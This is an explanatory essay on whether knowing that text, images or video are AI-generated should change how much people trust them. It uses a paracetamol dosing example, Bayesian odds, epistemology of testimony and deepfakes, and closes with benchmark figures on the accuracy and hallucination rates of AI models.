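# Should knowing that content is AI-generated change how much people trust it?

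## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, sound and video on request. Much of what people now read and watch comes from such systems, wholly or in part, and people often cannot tell from the content alone. A reader may find out because the publisher attaches a notice, a detector finds a hidden pattern in the file, or the person who posted the content admits it. The reader then knows something about the content's provenance, meaning who or what made it, by what process, and who published it. Whether that knowledge should affect trust is a question for philosophers and psychologists, and also for lawmakers, since the European Union and other places now have disclosure rules.

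A small example makes the question easier to handle. Here is some advice about paracetamol, a common painkiller:

> An adult can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in any 24 hours.

The figures match those in *About paracetamol for adults*, a page for patients from the NHS, the British health service. But that page also includes a caution, missing from the paragraph, that someone who weighs less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. A reader who didn't already know this could reread the paragraph many times without noticing the omission.

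Suppose she first finds the paragraph on a web forum, with no author. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus describes five methods that people use to decide whether to believe a claim they find online. She can ask whether the source has any authority, but that doesn't help when there is no author. She can judge the style (the doses and units look professional) and the plausibility of the content (two tablets sounds about right). If she already knows about the four-hour gap, she can check that the paragraph gets it right and trust the rest on that basis, which Magnus calls calibration. Or she can look at several sources and believe only what they repeat. She ends up with some degree of confidence in the paragraph.

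Suppose she now learns that a pharmacist wrote the paragraph. Her confidence presumably rises. Suppose instead she learns that an AI system wrote it. The words are the same, and she probably could not have guessed who wrote them. In the MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people without medical training read answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model, and could not reliably tell them apart.

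### Belief, checking and value

Learning that an AI system wrote the paragraph could change how strongly the reader believes that eight tablets is the limit. How closely she checks the claim is a separate decision. She could believe the AI system's paragraph almost as firmly as the pharmacist's and still read the leaflet in the box, because reading it takes a minute and an overdose is dangerous. She could also believe the claim less firmly without checking it any more closely, if she already follows the NHS advice to check the packet or leaflet every time.

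Researchers can measure the two responses separately. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice, and asked about each one whether the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion. People trusted the accurate advice considerably more, though they missed some errors: 41 of the 115 agreed that a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. Disclaimers such as a reminder that the chatbot cannot diagnose had no consistent effect on the wish for a second opinion. (The study was exploratory. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the researchers themselves decided which answers counted as accurate.)

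Learning the paragraph's origin may also change how much she values it as a piece of work, and so how much credit or gratitude she thinks its author deserves. This matters little for a paracetamol dose but a great deal for a job applicant's cover letter, because the employer is reading to judge the writer. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) treats this kind of writing as having a separate purpose from teaching or entertaining. An employer could believe every sentence in an AI-written letter and still think less of it, without any inconsistency.

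### Whether people do, whether they should, and whether to tell them

Whether people trust content less when they believe an AI system made it is a factual question that experiments can answer. Psychologists at the University of Würzburg ran an early one, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2024. According to MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*, more than 2,000 participants rated identical medical advice. One group believed it came from a doctor, another from a chatbot, and a third from a doctor who had an AI system's help. The two groups that believed AI was involved trusted the advice less than the first group did and rated it less empathetic, but found it about equally easy to understand.

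Results of this kind may not generalise far. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a newer experiment that compared a human nurse with AI sources. Participants found advice with a conservative slant less credible whatever its source, and they trusted a source labelled as a specialised "AI nurse" no more than an ordinary chatbot. Landrum, one of the researchers, concluded that whether people trust AI is "probably too simple a question".

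Whether people *should* trust the content less is a normative question, and the Würzburg result does not settle it. The drop in trust was not necessarily a mistake, because participants could not have known that the advice was identical in every condition. Someone who sees one paragraph with one notice has to judge it by how reliable paragraphs with that notice generally are, which the experiment did not measure. The drop also does not show that people are cautious enough. They may trust AI advice less than a doctor's and still trust it more than it deserves, and the MIT Media Lab's title claims overtrust.

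A separate policy question is whether someone should have to tell readers that content is AI-generated. A "yes" to the normative question does not guarantee a "yes" here, since readers might overreact to the notice, or publishers might attach it to so much content that nobody looks at it. A person could also think that origin is no guide to accuracy but that readers have a right to know it. Opinion depends partly on whether someone is reading or writing. Fang and colleagues gave 727 people descriptions of reading and writing situations, and those who took the reader's part were more likely to call disclosure necessary than those who took the writer's. The gap was widest when the writer had let the AI system take the lead, a case in which readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less.

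### What "AI-generated" covers

So far the paragraph has had one of two authors, a pharmacist or an AI system. Real cases are messier. Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, propose a scale of six levels, which they compare to the engineering scale for self-driving cars. For the paracetamol paragraph, the levels come out roughly like this:

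| Level | How the paragraph came about |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The pharmacist writes it without any AI tool. |
| 1, Automation | The pharmacist writes it and runs a spelling and grammar checker. |
| 2, Brainstorming | The pharmacist asks a chatbot for an outline, then writes every sentence. |
| 3, Moderate AI | The pharmacist writes it, and a chatbot lightly edits it without changing the meaning. |
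| 4, Major AI | A chatbot contributes as much as a human co-author would. |
| 5, Full AI | A chatbot writes it, and someone copies it whole. |

A yes-or-no notice doesn't show how much of the content is AI-generated. Goumiri and colleagues quote a marketing firm's figure that up to 74% of new web pages contain some AI-generated content. Even if the figure is right, "some" could mean one stock sentence or the entire page. According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on labels for news, a bare "AI-generated" label lowers belief in a headline because readers suppose that no human was involved.

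The six-level scale also has a gap, because it tracks who wrote a text, while someone looking for a safe dose would probably rather know who checked it. Level 5 applies to a document copied from a chatbot regardless of any human editing afterwards. So if a pharmacist has a chatbot write the paragraph, compares every figure with the official guidance and adds the missing caution about body weight, the result gets the same rating as chatbot output that a website publishes automatically, with nobody reading it.

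Translations are also hard to classify. If the pharmacist wrote the paragraph in Polish and an AI system translated it into English, the system chose every English word, although the numbers came from the pharmacist. It helps to call content "AI-generated" only when an AI system mainly chose its wording, image or sound, and "AI-edited" when a person wrote it and a system changed it but left most of the person's wording in place. The translated paragraph then counts as AI-generated, even though the advice is still the pharmacist's.

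Other researchers describe AI involvement along several dimensions instead of a single scale. Fang and colleagues use four: whether the writer could have produced the text without the system, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the system, and how much of its output went straight into the final version. If a pharmacist and a website owner who knows nothing about medicines both pasted in the same paragraph, they would differ on the first dimension, because only the pharmacist could have written it unaided. Effort made no significant difference to whether people thought disclosure necessary. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes a row of six coded ratings that an author can attach to a whole document or to a single paragraph. Paragraph-level ratings would suit a leaflet in which only the dosing advice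 came from a chatbot.

### Testimony, justification and defeaters

A reader who takes the pharmacist's word is relying on what philosophers call *testimony*, which is telling others that something is so and inviting them to believe it on the teller's word. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or their own date of birth rests on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts two cases. If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you are clearly entitled to believe it. If a stranger tells you the same thing, it is much less clear that you are, even if you have no particular reason to doubt the stranger. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer may believe a person's word in cases like the stranger's. The pharmacist's paragraph is plainly testimony, but whether an AI system's paragraph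 is also testimony depends on who, if anyone, is telling the reader something.

A belief has *justification* when the person who holds it has the kind of grounds that make a belief likely to be true. Someone who guesses the right dose of a medicine has a true belief without justification. A justified belief can also be false, for example when someone relies on a misprinted dose in an otherwise careful leaflet.

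A *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. In its example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater undermines the person's reason for holding the belief. Its example is a visitor to a factory who sees widgets that look red, then learns from the superintendent that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer gives the visitor a reason to think so.

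For the paracetamol reader, a leaflet in the box giving a lower limit would be a rebutting defeater. The notice that an AI system wrote the paragraph contains no information about paracetamol, so if it is a defeater, it must work like the red light, by weakening the link between reading the paragraph and being right about the dose. Later information can also cancel a defeater. If she learns that a pharmacist checked the AI system's figures, she regains much of her original justification. This is one reason the differences between kinds of AI involvement matter so much.

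### Changing a belief by the right amount

Defeaters come in degrees, and probability theory offers a way to say how large a change should be. The convenient form uses odds. The odds of a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines them, are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 90% chance of being true has odds of 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

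posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the reader gives the claim before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those she should give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains that if the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence supports both possibilities equally and the odds should not change.

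Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 paragraphs of dosing advice that look just as good as this one to the reader, 900 are right and 100 contain an error. Her prior odds that this one is right are 9 to 1. Suppose also that AI systems wrote 270 of the right paragraphs (30%) and 60 of the faulty ones (60%). The likelihood ratio for "an AI system wrote it" is 30% divided by 60%, or one half, so her odds fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. Counting gives the same answer, since 270 of the 330 AI-written paragraphs are right. If pharmacists wrote 360 of the right paragraphs (40%) and 10 of the faulty ones (10%), the ratio for a pharmacist is 4, and learning that a pharmacist wrote the paragraph raises her odds from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, or about 97%.

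When her confidence falls from 90% to 82%, the chance of an error rises from 10% to 18%. That increase wouldn't matter for a film recommendation, but for a medicine it may well be enough to make her check the leaflet, so a modest change in belief can justify a large change in checking. The size of the fall also depends on where she starts. If she had begun at 50%, the same ratio of one half would have taken her down to 33%.

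With different numbers the ratio could be above 1, and learning that an AI system wrote the paragraph would then be a reason to trust it more. The true ratio depends on which system it was and what someone asked it. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six freely available chatbots three difficult cases, asking for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. The answers agreed with the medical literature 63% of the time on average, but the figure was 28% for Google Gemini and 94% for OpenEvidence, a system marketed to clinicians. The study tested versions available in the summer of 2025, on problems where even experts often give a range, so its results don't show how well a current system would answer a question about paracetamol. But the spread suggests that knowing an AI system wrote something is rather coarse evidence, and that it would help to know which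 system.

### Two opposed answers

One answer to the normative question is that a reader should judge the paragraph only by its content, whoever or whatever wrote it. Puchner takes a similar view in *Words, words, words*. After several hostile readers tried to dismiss one of his essays by claiming that AI had written it, he called this the "ad machinam fallacy", a new form of attacking the author instead of the argument.

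The opposing answer is that the source is part of the evidence, so the same words can deserve different degrees of belief depending on what produced them. TsviBT defends a strong version of this view in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, arguing that readers mainly care about the mind behind the words and that text from a large language model (the kind of system that runs a chatbot) has no such mind behind it. In terms of odds, the first answer sets the likelihood ratio at 1 for anyone who has already read the paragraph, while the second allows it to be higher or lower.

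## When the content makes its source irrelevant, and when it does not

Anyone who thinks readers should judge content alone has to explain why the source stops mattering once they have the content. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay about weighing experts against arguments, offers an explanation. In its opening example, two people each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Their listener, Arthur, thinks Barry has a 90% chance of being right and Charles a 10% chance.

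Two other people, David and Ernie, make surprising statements about physics and do give reasons. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's argument includes several steps he doesn't support. Arthur knows nothing about either man, and he again gives David's statement a 90% chance of being true and Ernie's 10%.

Authority and argument seem equally powerful until Arthur asks for the missing information. When Barry and Charles both give full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, Barry's authority gives him a minor advantage at best. When David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials, David's argument keeps him far ahead, whether or not the two are experts. Authority therefore adds little once someone fully knows the arguments, though a person who already knows the authority still has reason to hear them.

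### Screening off

Yudkowsky explains this asymmetry with a lawn sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and when it is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and whether it is night should no longer affect their estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowing that the sprinkler is on *screens off* the night, meaning it makes the night irrelevant to whether the pavement is slippery.

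With experts, the chain runs from truth to argument to expert belief. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts come across those arguments and form their beliefs accordingly (in theory, as Yudkowsky adds). An expert's belief is evidence for the claim because it is a sign that such arguments exist. A listener who has the arguments already has the middle link of the chain and doesn't need the sign. If P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, then

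P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The same reasoning, applied to an AI system instead of an expert, is the case for judging content alone. Once the reader has the argument, the likelihood ratio for "an AI system wrote it" is exactly 1, so learning this should not change how likely the reader thinks the conclusion is.

The equation holds only under fairly demanding conditions. The reader has to be able to follow every step, since otherwise the arguments are, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "just impressive noises". The argument also has to include every inference and piece of support that the author relied on, and it must not leave out any evidence on the other side. The paracetamol paragraph fails this last condition because it leaves out the caution about low body weight.

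Yudkowsky concedes that reliance on authority never disappears completely. Good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and hearing the evidence they did consider doesn't remove that advantage. Judging a single step of an argument may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, but he thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs that difference. When he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, for example, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

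Readers of the essay disagreed about how often the conditions hold. One commenter objected that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually rely too much on authority. A commenter writing 17 years later saw the opposite mistake in audiences for popular cranks, who tend to think they can follow all the technical arguments when they can't. Since one flaw can ruin an argument, a partial check may miss the flaw that matters. The second worry seems more pressing for AI-generated text, because a language model can present a bad case as fluently as a good one.

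### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call dismissing a claim because of where it came from the "genetic fallacy." Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) credits the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel and illustrates it with smoking bans. Nazi Germany had introduced such bans, and when Western countries later considered their own, the tobacco industry was quick to cite this history against them. The argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence, independent of the Nazis, that smoking is harmful.

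Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the standard example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have since established the structure so firmly that it no longer matters who suggested it or how. Yudkowsky explains that the original cause of a belief differs from all the support now known for it. Where that support is thin, he says, people do need to consider the source, and a reader, Hal Finney, suggested calling this legitimate use "the genetic heuristic". Yudkowsky gives the example of people who take a chess move from the computer Deep Blue. They can't evaluate the game tree themselves, so they trust the move because they understand what kind of program produced it.

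In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes a kind of argument in which the origin of a belief has to count. Sometimes the best explanation of why people hold a belief is that it is true, and the argument treats this as a reason to accept it. If everyone in a village thinks the bridge is unsafe, for instance, the most likely reason may be that they have seen it sway. Someone can answer that argument by showing that the belief began with a rumour. This reply is fair because the original argument also relied on how the belief began.

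Puchner's "ad machinam fallacy" is the genetic fallacy applied to AI. The charge seems right in his own case, since his critics had the essay and could have answered its argument. He admits he used to do the same to other people's posts. But trusting content less because it came from AI isn't always a fallacy. If a reader has only a claim and no argument for it, a reason to doubt the source is a reason to doubt the claim. It is an undercutting defeater, which weakens her grounds for believing the claim but gives her no reason to believe the opposite.

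Refusing to read something is also different from reading it and disbelieving it. In a comment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Patrick Lin called skipping anything that used AI a reasonable way to cope with having too much to read, particularly now that people can use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. He said he wasn't necessarily calling such posts wrong. A reader who follows his policy will miss some good arguments, but she commits no fallacy, because she draws no conclusion about whether the arguments are sound.

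Readers sometimes learn where a text came from only after absorbing its claims. *The Genetic Fallacy* advises people who come to distrust a source to reconsider everything they accepted from it, without assuming it was all false. This can be hard. One commenter, whose close friend had turned out to be a compulsive liar, found that he remembered some of the friend's claims as facts but had forgotten who told him.

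### Proofs and checkable arguments

A computer-checked proof comes closest to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions in full. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The check fails if there is a gap in the argument, so the reader doesn't have to follow the steps herself. The author also can't have left out good evidence against the theorem, because a valid proof from true axioms guarantees that the theorem is true. The theorem is equally secure whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. The reader still has to trust the proof checker and read the formal statement to confirm that it matches its English description, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

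In July 2026, in the comments under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Matthew Braham asked readers to suppose that an AI system had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Would its proof not be worth reading? Another philosopher, Kenny Easwaran, mentioned claims that AI systems are worse than people at coming up with reusable ideas on the way to a proof, though he wasn't sure they were accurate. If they are, a proof's origin could affect how much a mathematician expects to learn from it, but not whether the theorem is true.

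Arguments in ordinary prose are harder to check. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written philosophy, though he accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and expertise, so they also need evidence about the quality of the evidence. He counts an expert human's authorship as such evidence, even if an AI system had produced exactly the same text, because experts' word choices reflect things they are sensitive to without being aware of it. He doubts that an expert who merely approves an AI system's draft contributes the same sensitivity, because it is easy to accept a phrase that is only roughly right.

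Schwitzgebel's argument concerns readers who cannot fully check what they read, so it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's. A commenter who goes by Meme described being in this position after asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, to continue some half-written philosophy papers. Now and then, Meme found a passage of reasoning hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and was worth the effort of working out, but had no such confidence in Claude's. This difference should mostly vanish once a reader has worked through the passage and found that it makes sense. Until then, she is relying on the author, and whether that author is a human or an AI bears on whether she should keep going.

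Peer review may also make authorship nearly irrelevant. Dale Miller pointed out that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online, but that acceptance by *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of quality that authorship hardly matters after that. That would undercut Schwitzgebel's advice to journals. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that papers vary dramatically in quality even at top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any reviewer. Miller answered that this is a reason to prefer a philosopher one already respects. Between an unknown human and an AI system, he couldn't say how much more inclined he should be to read the human's paper. Miller's argument seems stronger, because most of the authority in Grumpy Logician's example comes from a particular person's record, and readers learn very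 little about that record from knowing only that the author is human.

TsviBT would reject the terms of this discussion because text never makes the thought behind it irrelevant. This objection is about who stands behind the words.

### Reports the reader cannot check

The paracetamol paragraph contains figures but no argument, so the reader is in the position Arthur was in when he had only Barry's and Charles's assertions. How much the reader should trust the figures depends on how much more likely the source is to produce them if they are right than if they are wrong.

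Reports of a recent event can be identical and still differ in how much evidence they provide, and a reader can tell them apart only by knowing where they came from. Suppose a short text says that the bridge in some town closed this morning. If a local reporter wrote it, she probably did so because the bridge closed, and on a normal morning she would have written about something else. If a language model wrote it with no access to news from the town, it could have produced the same sentence whether the bridge was open or shut, so the text is almost no evidence of a closure. If the model searched the web and summarised the reporter's story, the text again depends on what happened to the bridge, but the model could have introduced an error.

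The reader can often avoid this dependence by finding evidence closer to the fact. In *Hug the Query*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, the Wright brothers say that their plane will fly, and the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin doesn't believe them. Someone judging by authority alone would side with Kelvin. Someone who can follow the brothers' calculations has much less reason to care about authority, and someone who watches the plane take off can ignore Kelvin entirely. Similarly, once the paracetamol reader has read the dosing section of the leaflet in the box, the web paragraph and its author hardly matter.

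Yudkowsky admits that checking isn't always possible, because people may lack the background or the time, or the information may be private. Whether a report can be checked therefore depends on the reader as well as the content. A pharmacist can compare the paracetamol paragraph with what she knows, and might notice the missing caution at once. The parent of a feverish teenager at two in the morning may have only the paragraph, so knowing where it came from is more useful to that parent.

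### Photographs and recordings

A photograph's value as evidence depends on how it was made, because it contains no reasoning for a reader to check. Light from the scene formed the image, and a different scene would have produced a different image, whatever the photographer believed. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates this with a painting of a Greek temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had visited the temple, and something seemed wrong when she saw the painting in Berlin. She later looked up a photograph and found the painter had shown the temple from an angle that does not exist. Following the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, Rini treats a painting as a kind of testimony, which depends on the painter's skill and honesty, and a photograph as closer to seeing the thing itself.

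Because recordings do not depend on anyone's word in this way, people can use them to check what others say. Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes a recording corrects testimony directly. In 1974, after months of denials by President Nixon, an Oval Office tape showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Rini thinks the indirect effect of recordings matters more. People who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it truthfully, so it is more reasonable to rely on their word even if nobody produces a recording.

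Deepfakes are realistic recordings of things that never happened, made with machine learning. Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), argues that they reduce how much information videos carry. Atencia-Linares and Artiga, in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), explain his measure before criticising his conclusion. A video carries the information that an event happened if the video is more probable given the event than without it. It carries more information the higher the ratio of these two probabilities, which is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. Fallis compares this to the way a coral snake's bright bands become a weaker sign of venom where harmless snakes have evolved the same bands, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

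In Atencia-Linares and Artiga's illustration, a video of a politician committing a crime has a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes exist and a 50% chance afterwards. Invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose 1,000 politicians are accused of bribery, 100 of them are guilty, and genuine videos exist of 45 of the guilty ones. While faking is difficult, only 5 of the 900 innocent politicians have a fake video made of them, so 45 of the 50 videos are true, or 90%. Once faking is easy, 45 innocent politicians have one, so only 45 of the 90 videos are true. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 81 to 9. A video is still substantial evidence, since it raises the chance of guilt from 10% to 50%, but the 45 genuine videos are much weaker evidence than before, even though the videos themselves haven't changed.

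This calculation assumes that viewers can't tell fake videos from real ones. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people did no better than chance and also overestimated their own ability. An expert who can spot fakes would get more information from the same video.

Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that this damage depends on how likely relevant fakes are to exist, rather than on whether they actually exist or merely could be made. A video of a politician uttering a slur is harder to trust than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake, because people have far more reason to fake the slur. For similar reasons, fake videos of politicians do little to undermine a video of one's own friends. This fits the likelihood ratio well. The ratio falls as it becomes more probable that this particular video would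 exist even if the event had not happened, and that probability depends on motive as well as technology.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but deny that the loss is serious. They argue that photography has counterparts to several things that keep signals in nature honest despite mimics. Most people who share photographs want to show what something looks like, and most people who look at them want to know. Cameras work automatically, which limits how much anyone can interfere. News organisations punish photographers who doctor pictures. Faking a photograph also takes more resources than taking an honest one. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) makes the same point about recordings and gives it as a reason why people trust them. When Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote, making a convincing deepfake took a powerful graphics processor, editing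 skill and a lot of footage of both people involved.

That last protection is now much weaker, because typing a request to an image or video generator is about as easy as pointing a phone. Atencia-Linares and Artiga had already accepted that photographs could lose their value as signals if dishonest ones became as easy to make as honest ones and the other protections were too weak. The remaining protections are mainly social. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that social norms were always an important part of why people could trust recordings, and that the long history of doctored photographs makes deepfakes less new than they seem.

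He may well be right that trust can survive on that basis, but it would be a different sort of trust. A viewer who believes a video because a careful newspaper published it is relying on the newspaper's word. Rini's main worry is similar. She fears that people will stop accepting any recording as decisive. Recordings would then be only as reliable as the people who made them and could no longer serve as a check on what people say. A politician caught on tape could plausibly call the tape a fake.

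Fallis and Rini discuss what happens to recordings in general once fakes are common. Learning that one particular video is AI-generated has a more drastic effect, which a dice example from Yudkowsky's essay on authority helps explain. If someone rolls two dice and reveals that the first shows a 6, nobody learns anything about the second, but if the total is already known to be 7, the second must be a 1. A video is like the total because either a real event or a video generator can account for it. Before anyone has seen a video, somebody's use of a video generator is no evidence of whether a politician took a bribe. After a video of the bribe has appeared, learning that it came from a generator means the video is no longer a reason to believe the bribe happened.

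The viewer should then go back to roughly what she believed before seeing the video, without concluding that the politician is innocent. A generated image can also be accurate, as a diagram of the heart might be, but she has to rely on whoever vouches for it, as she would with a painting. The label "AI-edited" is a much weaker warning if the editing only brightened a dark photograph, because the link between scene and image is mostly intact. If the system added or removed a person, that part of the image has lost the link.

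### The same polished text from two sources

In *midtermist12's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant writes that a long, well-structured text used to show that the writer had some familiarity with the topic and had put in some effort, but that text in a typical AI style doesn't, since a ten-word prompt might have produced it. Another participant finds this a strong point but still thinks a compelling text deserves similar scrutiny whether or not it shows signs of AI use.

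Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose that 60% of claims of a certain kind are true, whether people or an AI system make them. People write polished prose 80% of the time when the claim is true, but only 30% of the time when it is false, because they tend to know less about the subject in those cases. The AI system writes polished prose 95% of the time for true claims and 90% for false ones.

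The reader now sees one polished paragraph. If a person wrote it, the likelihood ratio for the polish is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the AI system wrote it, the ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, which raises the probability only from 60% to 61%. The reader should therefore believe the human version considerably more, even though the words are the same and the AI system's claims are true as often as people's, because polish is a sign of knowledge in a person's writing but not in the AI system's. A reader who doesn't know the origin, and thinks the two equally common, should be at about 69%. Learning the origin gives her evidence that should move her to 80% or 61%, even though she has already read the whole paragraph.

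Next, suppose she looks the claim up in a reference work that is 50 times more likely to support a true claim than a false one, and finds that it supports the claim. The probability that the claim is true rises to 99.5% for the human version and 98.8% for the AI version, so the gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to less than one.

| | Human writer | AI system, 60% of claims true | AI system, 90% of claims true |
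|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| After reading the polished text | 80% | 61% | 90.5% |
| After the independent check | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Strictly speaking, the check doesn't screen off the origin. A commenter on *Hug the Query* asked whether watching the plane fly really screens off Kelvin's authority or just brings the probability close to 100%, and the second description fits here. The odds that the claim is correct are about two and a half times as high for the human version as for the AI version, both before and after the check. After it, the chance of an error is 0.5% for the human version and about 1.2% for the AI version. That difference hardly matters for an ordinary claim, though it might matter to someone setting doses for a whole hospital. The check also has to be independent, because agreement with a reference work shows very little if the AI system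 copied its claim from that work.

The last column of the table assumes instead that 90% of the AI system's claims are true overall. Its polished paragraph then has a 90.5% chance of being true, well above the human one, even though its polish is still almost no evidence of truth. The AI system's paragraph can also be more likely to be true when both sources are equally accurate. In the original example, where 60% of claims from either source are true, a *clumsy* paragraph has a 30% chance of being true if a person wrote it and a 43% chance if the AI system did, because clumsiness is stronger evidence of error in a person's writing than in the AI system's.

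Polished text from the AI system is as reliable as polished text from the human writers once about 79% of the system's claims are true, before polish is taken into account. Readers can't tell from the prose whether a particular system is that accurate on a particular kind of question, so someone has to measure its accuracy.

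## What AI origin predicts about accuracy

AI systems differ widely in accuracy, even on a single test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on the same 50 problems in theoretical physics. The best solved 49 and the worst solved 21.

The problems came from specialists and had never been published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. All five systems could search the web and run their own code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 (98%), at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. The researchers ran each system only once, so a second run might change the scores a little. The problems also call for known techniques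 rather than new ideas, and the researchers graded only the final answers. A physics essay by GPT-6 Astra could therefore be less reliable than its 98% score suggests.

### Facts recalled from memory

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can guess or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

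The rates differed widely between models in autumn 2026. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model and the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures leave out every question the model got right, so they don't mean that 59% of what GPT-6.2 Astra writes is false. Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best overall score, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12% and given a partial answer or none on the other 9%. That makes its hallucination rate about 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with two invented models.

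| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Invented model that knows less but rarely guesses | 50% | 2% | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Invented model that knows nearly everything and always guesses | 97% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

The last column is the relevant one for a reader who already has an answer. The model with the worst possible hallucination rate does best there because it guesses on so few questions. The hallucination rate is still useful to a reader who suspects that a question is obscure, since it indicates how likely the model was to decline to answer rather than guess.

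The questions are deliberately hard, and in October 2026 the firm removed those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Neither column therefore shows how likely an error is in an ordinary paragraph about paracetamol.

### Voting rules and the news

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on real voter questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Its researchers entered popular searches from Google's autocomplete, word for word, into seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

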